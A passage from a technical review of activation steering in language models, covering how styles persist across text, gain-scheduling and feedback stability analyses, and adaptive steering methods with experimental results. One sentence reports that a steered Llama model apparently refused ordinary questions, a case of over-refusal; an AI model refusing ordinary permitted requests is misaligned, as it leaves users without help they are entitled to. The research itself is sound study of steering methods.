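| Qwen3-30B, 24,000 tokens | 6.69 | 6.79 | 6.91 | 7.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 tokens | 6.23 | 7.80 | 6.59 | 6.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24,000 tokens | 6.15 | 7.91 | 6.62 | 6.80 |

Tripling the amount of old text hardly weakened either form of steering. On Qwen3, the written instruction lost most of its advantage over the unsteered model, but on Llama it remained the best method at both lengths. CAA's stability is less impressive on Qwen3, where it barely outperformed no steering to begin with. The experiment also had no condition without opposite-style text, so most of the weakening may already have happened within the first 8,000 tokens.

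Spoken instructions can change a style within one reply, at least early in a conversation. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), a user asked two voice models, Gemini Live and GPT-4o, to sound angry in the first turn and sad in the second. Both sounded sad in their second reply. Each model had given only one angry reply by then, so there was little angry speech in the conversation to influence the next reply.

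### A switch within a list

A switch can happen much faster when the text is a list. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models tended to name several related animals in a row, such as sea creatures, before moving to another group.

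The researchers stopped each list in the middle of such a run and chose a target category that did not include the current animal. They added a steering vector for that category at a single layer and checked whether the next animal belonged to it, repeating this 100 times per category. The added vector was half as long as the typical residual stream vector at that layer, or a quarter as long for one easily disrupted model.

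One type of steering vector averaged the directions for the names of individual animals in the category, and in Gemma-2-9B it succeeded with probability up to 0.68. Another type used a single word for the category, such as "water", and reached 0.45. The name-based vector worked best at layer 40 of 42, where it probably just makes the animals' names more likely. The category-word vector worked best at layer 32, so it may have acted on something closer to the category itself.

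Each trial contains one switch and one scored animal, so it doesn't show whether the list stayed in the new category or drifted back. A list of animals is also easier to redirect than a conversation. Gemma-2-9B changed category at 29% of its items without any steering. Leckie and colleagues found a general "switching" direction that raised this rate to 70%, and reversing the direction lowered the rate to 7%. A model's tendency to leave a subject is therefore partly separate from its choice of the next one, so a vector for the new category alone may not be the quickest way to switch the model to it.

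### Text that outlasts the vector

The text is the hardest to reset of the three channels that carry an edit forward. Turning off the technical vector doesn't delete the terse replies the assistant has already written, and a language model tends to keep the style of the text it is continuing.

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, steered models by pushing a single neuron instead of adding a category vector, then stopped pushing mid-generation to see whether the effect would persist. Pushing one neuron made Qwen3-4B answer English prompts in Chinese, and pushing another made Llama-3.1-8B multiply numbers that it should have added. After the push ended, the switch to Chinese persisted in 83–100% of cases, but the switch to multiplication persisted in only 8–33%.

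A second test showed that the Chinese continued because the text already written was enough to sustain it, even without edited entries in the cache. When Liu gave the model an opening in Chinese without pushing any neuron, it continued in Chinese for 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when the opening was ordinary. This fits the replay test in *VERS*, where cached edits barely changed later tokens once the text was held fixed.

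How long an old mode lingers may therefore depend on the kind of behaviour. A language, tone or layout has to stay consistent from one sentence to the next, so the text already written keeps the model in the old mode, whereas the model can choose an arithmetic operation afresh each time. Format can also persist over long stretches. Zhu and Zhu found that steering only the start of a response could determine how the model formatted its final answer after a passage of reasoning.

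Earlier text in a conversation can pass a style from one model to another. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a second model took over a conversation from a first, and its next reply shifted towards the first model's style by 6.52 on a classifier's log-odds scale. When the experimenters rewrote the earlier replies in the second model's style, the shift shrank by 3.61 for the locally run models. When they used a third model's style, the reply shifted towards that model's style instead. No steering vector was involved, so the effect came from the wording of the earlier replies. Some rewrites lost content, and excluding those reduced the effects by 20–40%.

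Steering may not overcome the influence of the old text if that text is bad enough. In the *Typhoon* experiments, 82% of unsteered continuations were clean after ten clean passages, compared with 28% after ten degenerate ones. Constant steering away from degenerate text did no better than not steering. Discarding bad continuations and generating new ones raised the clean share by 15 percentage points on contaminated contexts.

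A single φ describes this kind of memory poorly, because a numbered list can hold its form for a page and then stop abruptly rather than fade steadily. When the daughter reports the double dose, the caution vector may change the reply's content immediately while the layout still follows the earlier answers about the script. Researchers could separate the two effects by switching vectors at the same point in two copies of a conversation, one with its original replies and one with those replies rewritten in a neutral style. Any difference in how quickly the caution score rises would come from the old wording and its cached representation.

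## Letting the steering strength vary

A caution vector strong enough to overcome a page of terse answers about a script may be too strong once the reply has turned cautious. One remedy is to vary the strength α during generation, steering strongly when the text is far from the target and weakly when it is close. This reduces steering where little is needed, but it can make the scores unstable, because α may then depend on the scores it changes.

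### Gain scheduling in aircraft

Engineers faced the same problem in flight control. A small movement of an aircraft's elevator (the hinged tail flap that raises or lowers the nose) has a much larger effect at high speed than near landing speed, so a controller tuned for one speed is too weak or too strong at another. *Gain scheduling* sets the controller's strength, or gain, according to a measured condition such as airspeed or altitude.

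*Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* (Leith and Leithead) describes the usual procedure. The designer picks a set of operating points, approximates the system with a linear model at each point, and designs a linear controller for each model. In operation, the measured variable determines which controller is used or how neighbouring ones are blended.

This procedure guarantees very little. Shamma and Athans (1988), in *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems*, point out that every local design can be excellent while the complete system is not even stable. Engineers had relied on two rules of thumb, which Shamma and Athans turned into mathematical conditions:

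- *The scheduling variable should change slowly.* Each local design assumes constant conditions, so conditions must stay nearly constant while the controller does its work.
- *The scheduling variable should capture the system's nonlinearity.* At any given value of the variable, the rest of the system should behave almost linearly.

It also matters whether the variable follows a plan fixed in advance or is the system's own output. Leith and Leithead note that the second case is harder to analyse because the output and the system affect each other. They add that Shamma and Athans's conditions for this case generally hold only near a single operating point, although gain scheduling is meant to cover many. Even in simpler cases, engineers often cite the slow-change condition but rarely calculate how slow the change must be.

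### The frozen-strength test

The *frozen-strength test* evaluates a steering rule the way these designers evaluate a controller. It holds α fixed at each value the rule can produce and checks whether the alignment score is stable at that value.

Take the carry-over model with φ = 0.6, g = 0.5 and an unsteered resting level of 0:

next score = 0.6 × score + 0.5 × α

If α is fixed, a deviation of 1 in the score becomes 0.6 at the next token. This slope is the same for every fixed α, so every fixed strength passes the test.

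Now let the strength fall as the score rises, along a logistic curve of height 4 and steepness 4, centred at 2.5:

α = 4 / (1 + exp(4 × (score − 2.5)))

The strength is close to 4 for low scores, exactly 2 at a score of 2.5 and close to 0 for high scores. A score of 2.5 is a resting point, because 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. At that point the curve falls by 4 for each unit of score, so a small upward deviation also weakens the next push, by 0.5 × 4 = 2 times its own size. The true slope is therefore

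0.6 − 2 = −1.4

A small deviation changes sign and grows by 40% at every token. From a starting score of 2.6, the model gives 2.36, 2.69, 2.26 and 2.81, and the score eventually alternates between about 2.06 and 2.94. The frozen-strength test does not detect this because holding α fixed removes the −2 term.

In general, the slope equals φ plus g times the slope of the strength curve, and it must lie between −1 and 1. With these values of φ and g, the strength can fall by up to 3.2 or rise by up to 0.8 for each unit increase in score.

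The model also shows why the engineers' two cautions matter. An alignment score can change a lot in one token, so it is a fast scheduling variable. If the rule instead uses a running average in which the current score has a weight of only 0.1, the same logistic curve becomes stable, and deviations shrink by about a quarter per token. However, the rule then reacts more slowly when the text really changes.

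The second caution applies when the response g depends on something that the rule ignores. Suppose the rule lowers the strength by 2 for each unit of score. With g = 0.5, the slope is −0.4, which is stable. If the same vector has twice the effect in an emotional conversation, so that g = 1, the slope is −1.4, which is unstable. A developer who tested the rule only on questions about scripts would not see this instability.

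### Two controllers that match at every fixed setting

MathWorks' *Hidden Couplings in Gain-Scheduled Control*, which reworks several examples from Rugh and Shamma's survey *Research on gain scheduling* (2000), shows the same failure in a complete control system. The system's output flattens off as it approaches 1, so the controller needs a higher gain there. The controller responds to both the current error and the accumulated error. One version of the controller multiplies the error by the gain and then accumulates the result, and the other accumulates the error and then multiplies the total by the gain.

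When the gain is constant, it makes no difference whether it is applied before or after accumulating, and MathWorks found identical responses from the two versions at five fixed settings. When MathWorks then let the output set the gain, both versions could move the output to 0.3. With a target of 0.7, the version that accumulates first went into a lasting cycle, while the other settled.

In the version that cycles, any change in the output immediately rescales the whole accumulated total. Linearising the equations shows that, at an output of p, this adds a self-reinforcing term of 2p × artanh(p) against a damping of 4/3. This term exceeds the damping when p is above about 0.725, which matches the limit MathWorks gives. The requested level of 0.7 is just below this limit, so a large change can start a cycle even when small deviations would die out. Checking the true slope at the resting point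 is therefore better than the frozen-strength test, but it still covers only small disturbances.

The cycle disappeared when MathWorks set the gain from the requested level instead of the output. The equivalent in steering is to set the strength of the caution vector from an outside signal, such as the daughter's report of a double dose, rather than from how cautious the reply already sounds.

Rugh (1995), in *Gain Scheduling For Robust Linear Controllers*, calls this kind of unplanned feedback *hidden coupling terms*. Rugh and a colleague found many of them in a proposed missile autopilot. Rugh also reports that controllers worked better with a fast-changing variable if they used its rate of change or recent values as well as its current value. The steering rules below use only the current activation or the number of tokens written.

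### Contextual Linear Activation Steering

A rule's *multiplier* measures how the rule changes differences in score. If two tokens are identical except that their scores differ by 1 before the edit, the multiplier is the difference between their scores after it. A fixed vector raises both scores equally, so its multiplier is 1.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, calculate the strength from the activation itself. Their method (CLAS) adds αd to the residual stream h, where d is a steering vector of length 1 and

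α = c · h + constant

The part of h that lies along d contributes (c · d) × score to this strength. The edited score is therefore

(1 + c · d) × score + offset

where the offset comes from the constant and the rest of h. The multiplier is 1 + c · d.

In the three-number example, d is (2, 1, 2) divided by 3, and the token h = (1, 4, 0) has a score of 2. With c = (−0.3, 0, −0.3) and a constant of 1.8, α is 1.5 and the edited score is 3.5. A second token one unit further along d has a score of 3, an α of 1.1 and an edited score of 4.1. The edit shrinks the gap between the two tokens' scores from 1 to 0.6 because c · d = −0.4. A positive c · d would widen the gap, and a value below −1 would reverse the order of the scores.

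Training determines the value of c · d. Hsu and colleagues learned c and the constant separately for each layer from ten example completions per task, while keeping the model and d fixed. During training, an edit can affect later steering strengths through the cache, but the text always comes from the example, so the rule is never trained on text that its own steering has changed.

CLAS still worked well on generated answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Averaged over 11 tasks, its accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was 86.5%, compared with 65.1% at the best fixed strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.6% and 73.8%. The gains were largest for avoiding repetition and for step-by-step mathematics. CLAS gained almost nothing on positive sentiment and did slightly worse than a fixed strength on ornate vocabulary. The fixed method in this comparison uses one α for every layer, so part of the advantage may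 come from fitting the strength to each layer rather than to each token.

Hsu and colleagues also say CLAS avoided the severe damage to other abilities that fine-tuning caused. But in one of their detailed results, using CLAS to make Llama-3.1-70B refuse toxic requests lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 88 points, compared with 6 points at a fixed steering strength. The steered model was probably refusing ordinary questions.

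The strength can also change sign within one answer. In another test, the model had to return three labelled fields: a document rewritten with negative sentiment, the same document rewritten with positive sentiment, and an exact copy. The same vector produced either sentiment depending on its sign, so no fixed strength could do both rewrites. CLAS did both well and usually copied the document with a similarity above 0.98. The copy came last, so the two passages steered in opposite directions before it had little effect on it. However, the answers were at most 512 tokens long, and the field labels gave the rule its position in the answer. Since the prompt fixed those labels in advance, they were more like the requested level in the MathWorks example than like the system's output.

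### Resetting and reflecting the score

The two boundary rules of Herbster and colleagues edit only tokens whose alignment score is below a boundary m, which comes from their classifier.

Steer-to-Target-Projection resets any score below the boundary to a constant target, which is the average score of the good examples plus α times their standard deviation. Here α is fixed, but the size of the push varies from token to token. All tokens below the boundary end up with the same score, so the multiplier is 0.

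Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves a low score across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it:

edited score − m = (1 − 2α) × (score − m)

The rule multiplies the score's signed distance from the boundary by 1 − 2α. With α = 0.5, it places the score exactly on the boundary. With α = 1, it reflects the score across the boundary, so a token 2 units below ends up 2 units above. With α = 1.5, the same token ends up 4 units above.

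The two rules differ most just below the boundary, where the mirror rule barely moves a token and the target rule moves it all the way to the target. Under the target rule, a tiny difference in the score can switch a large edit on or off, and a multiplier cannot describe that jump (see "Oscillation when steering reacts to its own effect").

On Llama-3.3-70B, a fixed strength and both rules restored honesty to between about 62 and 77 on the 100-point scale, with similar coherence. They differed more in their side effects. The fixed strength damaged general ability the most and the mirror rule the least. The target rule preserved general ability nearly as well as the mirror rule, except when it steered Llama towards honesty. Both rules also produced less repetition than a fixed strength over several turns (see "Compounding over long answers and conversations").

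### Learned scaling

The graded gates of DSAS multiply an ordinary edit by a number between 0 and 1. If the full edit raises the score by 3, and the gate's value falls by 0.5 for each unit the score rises, then the edit multiplies score differences between tokens by 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. A strong edit combined with a steep gate can therefore reverse these differences, much as the mirror rule does.

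Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The table shows how toxic the continuations were with the gates added to contrastive activation addition (CAA). The team chose steering strengths that reduced fluency by at most 5% and knowledge by at most 3%, the same limits Fereidouni and colleagues used.

| Toxicity | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
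|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA, fixed strength | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Hsu and colleagues found much less benefit from DSAS, which scored about the same as a fixed strength or worse across their four models. The two sets of tests measure different things. DSAS learns when to steer, which helps if most text should stay as it is. In the main tests by Hsu and colleagues, the target behaviour is wanted for every prompt, so there is little to gain from steering less.

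To see whether fitting the gates to unsteered activations causes problems, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained gates with the steering switched on. With another steering method, this change lowered toxicity from 2.3% to 1.6% on Gemma, raised it from 4.0% to 5.2% on the smaller Qwen model, and barely affected it on the larger one. They conclude that the mismatch between fitting and use has little practical effect. But they trained on fixed sentences, so the test covers feedback between layers but not feedback through newly generated words. An average toxicity score would also hide swings from one token to the next.

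### Strength that fades with time

A strength that follows a clock avoids feedback altogether. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model*, starts with a very high strength α₀ and reduces it at each token t:

αₜ = α₀ / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α₀ = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first output token, 119 at the second and 50 at the third, and it drops below 1 at the fourteenth. The code then rescales the edited activation to its original length, so a strength of 400 replaces most of the activation's direction without changing its length.

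Xie used this schedule to make Gemma models reason step by step, with steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler features. A constant strength of 600 made the smaller model write "Since Since Since…", while a constant 200 avoided complete collapse but gave poor accuracy. On the larger model, fading the steering too slowly (k = 1 or 2) gave lower accuracy than the best settings, k = 3 on one set of maths problems and k = 4 on another.

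The fading vector raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 22.4% to 52.2%. Adding the word "to" after the prompt gave 51.6%, and putting eight worked examples in the prompt gave 69.7%. The fading vector therefore seems to work mostly by choosing the first word or two, after which the text itself keeps the model behaving as intended. For formatting instructions, such as writing only in capitals, Xie did not let the strength fade.

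Because αₜ depends only on t, the slope in the carry-over model stays at φ. The schedule therefore cannot cause the instability seen with the logistic curve, but it also cannot correct a reply that goes wrong later. In the three-vector assistant, t would have to reset at every switch. Without a reset, a caution vector that took over at token 300 would have a strength of about 0.0001.

### When multipliers matter across tokens

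It is fair to object that all these multipliers act within a single forward pass. A multiplier of 1.2 does not become 1.2 to the power of 4,000 over a 4,000-token answer, because only the part of an edit that g measures reaches the next token. If the steering vector has length 1, so that a strength of 1 raises the score by 1, the slope from one token to the next is

slope = φ + g × (multiplier − 1)

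The slope is φ when the multiplier is 1 or when g = 0. The table shows which multipliers keep the slope between −1 and 1.

| Carry-over φ | Response g | Lowest stable multiplier | Highest stable multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | −31 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −2.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | −11.7 | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | −12.3 | 1.07 |

The target rule has a multiplier of 0, which is well within the limits in every row as long as the score stays below the boundary. The mirror rule with α = 1 has a multiplier of −1, which is also stable, but in the second row the rule reaches the limit at α = 1.6. At its resting point, the logistic curve has a multiplier of −3, which is too low for the second row but stable in the others.

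Amplification is the greater risk when carry-over is high. With φ = 0.99, a CLAS rule with c · d = 0.1 gives a slope of 1.005, so a deviation grows about 4.5-fold over 300 tokens and almost 150-fold over 1,000, unless the scores leave the range where the linear model applies. The same rule is stable with φ = 0.9.

Edits at several layers can also compound. If 32 layers shared the same direction, each multiplied the score by 1.05, and nothing between them changed it, together they would multiply the score by about 4.8. Real layers use different directions and add their own contributions, so this example shows only why it is risky to judge each layer alone.

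None of these steering papers measures φ or g. In the *VERS* replay, cached edits barely affected most later words, which suggests that g through the cache is small. However, those edits were sparse and were made late in the network. CLAS steers every token after every layer, so more of its effect could pass through the cache.

A developer can measure the slope directly by generating many continuations from the same point, half of them with a small extra push at one token, and comparing the two halves' average scores at the next few tokens. The developer can then repeat the experiment with the strengths held at the values the rule set in the unpushed runs. If the deviation fades smoothly with the strengths held but changes sign and grows when the rule can adjust them, the varying strength is causing the instability.

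## Oscillation when steering reacts to its own effect

Steering whose strength falls smoothly as the score rises becomes unstable if the strength falls too steeply. A gate is the extreme case because it jumps between full steering and none at its threshold. That jump has no finite slope, but a simple geometric condition still predicts the gate's long-run behavior.

### Where each mode comes to rest

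A rule that switches modes based on the score divides the possible scores into regions, one for each mode. Each stable mode's resting point lies in one of these regions.

If a mode's resting point lies in another mode's region, the mode eventually switches itself off, because it moves the score towards a point where the rule selects a different mode. If this holds for every mode, switching never ends, even if the user's request stays the same and nothing is random.

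If a mode's resting point lies inside its own region, the mode can keep itself active. The score settles, the rule keeps selecting the same mode, and only an outside event can cause a switch. When several modes have this property, the system stays in whichever one it settles into first. This is called *lock-in*, and it is harmful when the first mode selected was wrong.

A developer can check the condition by keeping each mode on until the scores settle, then noting which mode the rule would pick from those scores. For the assistant with three vectors, that takes one long run per mode. If the rule would switch to a different mode at the end of every run, the assistant will never stop switching, but it can get stuck in any mode that the rule would keep.

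Take the carry-over model with φ = 0.9, g = 0.5, a strength of 1 and an unsteered resting level of 0. Constant steering takes the score to 5, and no steering takes it to 0. The outcome then depends on the gate:

- If the gate steers when the score is below 2, each resting point lies in the other mode's region, and switching never ends.
- If it steers when the score is below 6, the score settles at 5 and steering never turns off.
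- If it steers when the score is above 2, perhaps because it treats a high caution score as a sign of a medical topic, both modes can lock in. A score of 2.1 climbs to 5, and a score of 1.9 falls to 0.

### A gate that chatters

If the gate that steers below 2 starts at a score of 1.82, steering raises the score to 2.14. The gate then turns off, and the score falls to 1.92. The gate turns on again and raises the score to 2.23, then stays off while the score falls to 2.01 and 1.81, and the pattern almost repeats. The score stays between 1.8 and 2.3, because steering raises a score just below 2 to at most 2.3, and a score of 2 falls to 1.8 without steering. The gate switches on or off at about eight tokens in ten, or more than 3,000 times in a 4,000-token answer.

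Control engineers call this kind of oscillation *chattering*. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) describes it as small, high-frequency oscillation in a system's inputs. It arises in controllers that push an aircraft back whenever it strays from a target surface.

The table compares this gate with four alternatives in the same model.

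| Gate | Range of scores | Average score | Mode changes per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 2 | 1.80 to 2.30 | 2.0 | 8 |
| The same, reading a running average | 1.69 to 2.32 | 2.0 | 4 |
| On below 1.5, off above 2.5 | 1.40 to 2.64 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One threshold at 2, minimum stay of 5 tokens | 1.86 to 3.14 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Strength falls from 1 to 0 between 1.75 and 2.25 | settles at 2.05 | 2.05 | none |

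With separate on and off thresholds, the gate keeps its previous mode while the score is between them. Steering stays on for four tokens and off for six, so a cycle takes ten tokens. The gate switches a quarter as often as it does with a single threshold, but the score swings about two and a half times as far. The score moves by about 0.25 per token with either gate, so using two thresholds doesn't reduce its total variation. By contrast, *One-way pressure-independent valves with hysteresis and chattering* (2026) reports that two thresholds reduce the total variation of the flow in a mathematical model of gas passing through a valve.

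A minimum stay also slows the switching, but it raises the average score to 2.5 because the gate must keep steering after the score passes the threshold. Electronics designers face the same choice. *The ASD2 Chip for the Upgrade of the ATLAS MDT Chamber Readout* (2026) describes a particle-detector chip with both separate thresholds and a dead time, an enforced pause after each trigger. The dead time alone prevents rapid toggling, so the separate thresholds are redundant.

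Only the last gate in the table stops the cycle, because it replaces the jump with a ramp. Holding the score near 2 takes a constant strength of about 0.4. A ramp can supply that strength, but an on-off gate can only approximate it by steering about two tokens in five. In this model the ramp must be more than 0.26 wide, because a narrower one makes the slope at the resting point steeper than −1, which is the instability described in "Letting the steering strength vary".

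Real alignment scores also change from word to word for reasons unrelated to steering. When a score is near the gate's threshold, these changes may switch the gate on and off constantly, even if its edits have no effect on later tokens. Frequent switching alone is therefore not evidence of oscillation.

### Published rules with and without a jump

The two boundary rules of Herbster and colleagues show how much the jump matters. Suppose the boundary is at 2, with φ still at 0.9 and g at 0.5. If the target rule resets every score below the boundary to 3, its resting point is 2.5, which is above the boundary, where the rule does nothing. The score therefore chatters between 1.8 and 2.3, as it does with the simple gate. The mirror rule with α = 1 has no such jump, and the score settles at 1.82, just below the boundary.

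ORBIT's gates also open gradually from zero, whereas the steering strength jumps in the token-by-token version of CAST that Fereidouni and colleagues tested. Zhu and Zhu describe two more rules that vary the strength smoothly. Adaptive Activation Steering steers harder when a classifier gives the current activation a lower score. Dynamic Activation Composition tests steering at each token, measures how much it changes the next-word probabilities, and steers weakly if the change is small. Both rules probably weaken the steering as the text approaches the target, so they create feedback too, but whether they oscillate depends on how sharply they adjust the strength.

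### Two category vectors

With two vectors, each resting point is a pair of scores. Suppose each steered token adds 0.5 to the score for the vector being applied, and the caution and support vectors have a cosine of 0.6, so the token also adds 0.3 to the other score. The scores settle at 5 for caution and 3 for support under the caution vector, and at 3 for caution and 5 for support under the support vector.

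A rule that always steers toward the weaker category never stops switching. Applying the caution vector makes support the weaker category, so the rule switches to the support vector, which then makes caution the weaker one. In the model, the two vectors end up alternating at every token, and both scores stay within about 0.05 of 4. These steady scores are misleading because they exclude the direct push. Each token receives the full strength of only one vector, so the direct push changes direction from one token to the next.

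A rule that selects the higher-scoring category gets stuck on one category instead of oscillating when steering affects the text it scores. *ASA* picks the highest-scoring domain for each request, which is safe as long as steering has not influenced the text being scored. If the same kind of rule scored the assistant's own reply, the active vector would raise the score of its own category and so stay on.

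Suppose the assistant is comforting the daughter when she mentions that her father has taken another dose. If her message raises the unsteered caution score by 1.5, the scores settle at 4.5 for caution and 5 for support, so the rule keeps the support vector on. The message would have to raise caution by more than 2 to switch vectors. If the vectors were unrelated, it would have to raise caution by more than 5, so lock-in is harder to escape when the categories have less in common. Reading only the user's latest message prevents lock-in within a reply.

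### Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) presents Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), a gate designed with this feedback in mind, and analyses its stability. CLABS keeps the steering strength fixed and decides which tokens to steer. A *budget* sets the share of tokens that receive the vector.

At each token, the method reads the alignment score just before the edit and expresses it in standard deviations above or below its average in a calibration set. It then computes three numbers:

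error = setpoint − score

memory = (1 − β) × old memory + β × error

probability = p₀ + κₚ × error + κᵢ × memory

The *setpoint* is the controller's target score, which was 0.75 standard deviations above average in the experiments. The memory is a *leaky integral*, a running average of errors that gives older ones less weight. The method limits the probability to between 0 and 1, then steers the token with that probability. Calibration adjusts the constant p₀ until the gate uses its full budget.

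The default values are κₚ = 1, κᵢ = 0.2 and β = 0.2. If p₀ is 0.2, the old memory is 0.1, and the score is 0.4 below the setpoint, then the new memory is 0.16 and the chance of steering is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.032, or about 63%.

The steering reacts almost entirely to the current error, because the memory, which covers roughly the last five tokens, has a small weight. An error that persists raises the probability by 1.2 times its size, while one that changes sign at every token moves it by 1.02 times. A long drift therefore gets only about 17% more steering than a rapid oscillation of the same size.

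### The stability condition

To analyse the loop, Eshraghi and colleagues assume the carry-over model used throughout this section. (Their name for carry-over is activation persistence.) They substitute the steering probability into it and collect terms. The error and memory then follow

next (error, memory) = A × (error, memory) + constant + noise

A = [[a, −gκᵢ], [βa, 1 − β − βgκᵢ]]

with a = φ − gκₚ. The number a is the carry-over that remains after the immediate correction, the same slope that a fixed-strength test misses. The randomness of the coin goes into the noise. It averages out to zero, so it doesn't bias the steering in either direction.

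The theorem guarantees stability if both of these hold:

0 ≤ a < 1

0 ≤ gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + a) / β

The proof shows that both eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size. They are the solutions of

P(λ) = λ² − (sum of A's diagonal entries) × λ + (determinant of A) = 0

Under the standard Jury test, both solutions have magnitude less than 1 exactly when P(1) and P(−1) are positive and the determinant lies between −1 and 1. Here the determinant is (1 − β)a and P(1) is β(1 − a + gκᵢ), so the condition on a ensures that both meet their requirements. P(−1) is (2 − β)(1 + a) − βgκᵢ, and requiring it to be positive gives the limit on gκᵢ.

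With the default settings and illustrative values of φ = 0.6 and g = 0.3, a is 0.3 and gκᵢ is 0.06, far below its limit of 11.7. The eigenvalues are about 0.78 and 0.31, so the loop is stable and its slower component halves about every three tokens. The feedback also reduces the score's variance to about 1.09 times that of the noise added at each token, compared with 1.56 times for a gate that ignores the score.

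The theorem's limits are stricter than necessary. Because κₚ is 1, they require g to be no larger than φ, which is 0.6 in this example. The full Jury test allows g up to about 1.57. Between those values, the error changes sign at alternate tokens but still dies away. Beyond 1.57 the linear model diverges, but a probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the actual oscillation would persist at a limited size.

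### The remaining offset

The score does not settle exactly at the setpoint. The remaining error is

[(1 − φ)(setpoint − unsteered level) − gp₀] / [1 − φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ)]

If φ and g stay the same, the unsteered level is 0 and p₀ = 0.3, the score settles 0.28 below the setpoint of 0.75. Without the memory term, the gap would be 0.30.

An ordinary integral would keep growing until the error reached zero, but a leaky one stops growing once it equals the error. That is preferable in this example, because eliminating the error would mean steering every token, which defeats the purpose of a budget.

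The comparison also holds p₀ fixed, whereas the experiments readjust it for every setting. In the linear model, the average score depends only on the share of tokens steered:

average score = unsteered level + g × budget / (1 − φ)

CLABS and a coin flip with the same budget would therefore reach the same average. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the advantage they measured to differences in how strongly individual tokens respond. Their theory leaves out these differences, so it can explain the loop's stability but not the advantage.

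### What the experiments found

The tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors that reduced toxicity or induced fear or sadness. Each vector came from a sparse autoencoder and acted at one layer. The tests compared CLABS with several other gates at the same budgets, including random choice, gates that steer where the model is uncertain about the next word, and Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), a memoryless gate that steers the tokens with the lowest alignment scores. The share of tokens steered stayed within 4 percentage points of the budget.

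CFP and CLABS changed behaviour the most on all six combinations of model and target. With the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random choice or the uncertainty gates. When CLABS steered about half the tokens, it achieved 89–92% of the emotional shift from steering all of them.

A separate test steered Gemma away from toxicity while it answered 200 ordinary instructions. The table gives the perplexity of the answers, which measures how unexpected the text is to a language model. Lower values usually mean more fluent text. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered.

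| Share of tokens steered | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

Based on these figures, rapid switching itself seems to do little harm. At a 50% budget, a random gate changes mode at about half of all tokens, yet it produced more fluent text than constant steering did. A chattering gate might likewise behave much like sparse steering. Slower cycles could be worse for a reader, because a swing that lasts a paragraph is easier to notice than one that lasts two words.

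The benefit of memory is harder to establish. One judge model preferred the CLABS answers to unsteered ones 56.2% of the time at half budget, and the CFP answers 57.1% of the time. An ablation on Gemma, also at half budget, took the controller apart:

| Controller | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Memory only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
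| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Reacting to the current token accounts for three-quarters of the improvement over a constant probability. Memory adds the remaining 0.03, but this gain is uncertain because the standard deviation over three runs was 0.02 for each of the last two controllers.

### What the stability proof covers

The answers were short, limited to 64 tokens in the ablation, 128 in the behaviour tests and 256 in the instruction test. Each run used one steering direction, so the gate never switched between categories. The code also restored each edited activation to its original length, limited how far it could point along the vector, and penalised repeated words. Any of these corrections could suppress swings that the gate would otherwise cause.

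Eshraghi and colleagues did not estimate φ or g, so they have not shown that their settings meet the theorem's conditions. One indirect sign of feedback is that they calibrated the gates with steering on because, they report, calibrating with it off would make the gates steer too few tokens. That would happen if steering raised later scores. However, they explain it by saying that each edit lowers later alignment, which would make a gate that responds to low scores steer more often.

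The gate reads the edited layer just before the edit, so g measures only how changed words affect the next score. The linear model is a rough approximation at best because words change in jumps.

The proof also applies only while the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. With κₚ = 1, a change of one standard deviation in the score can move the probability from 0 to 1. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread as in calibration, at most about 38% of tokens can have a probability between those limits. For the rest, CLABS would either steer with certainty or not at all, much like a threshold gate.

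The coin flip makes the missing measurement easy because, among tokens with the same score, memory and steering probability, chance alone decides which ones receive the vector. The difference between the average next scores of the steered and unsteered tokens estimates g, and the dependence of the next score on the current one gives φ. Ordinary CLABS runs could supply all the data.

### Feedback across layers

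Some methods described as closed-loop use feedback that doesn't run from token to token. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) presents PID Steering, named after the standard industrial controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. The error at each layer is the difference between the average activations for desired and undesired training examples. The proportional term uses the current layer's error, the integral term adds up the errors from lower layers, and the derivative term uses the change in error from the previous layer.

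Overshoot occurred in both Qwen2.5-3B and a randomly initialised network with 150 layers. With the proportional term alone, part of the error remained in the upper layers. Adding the integral term removed this remaining error, but only after the error had swung far past zero. The derivative term reduced that swing. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, 5.80% of Llama 3 8B's continuations were toxic without steering, 1.21% with an existing steering method, and 0.72% when that method used all three terms.

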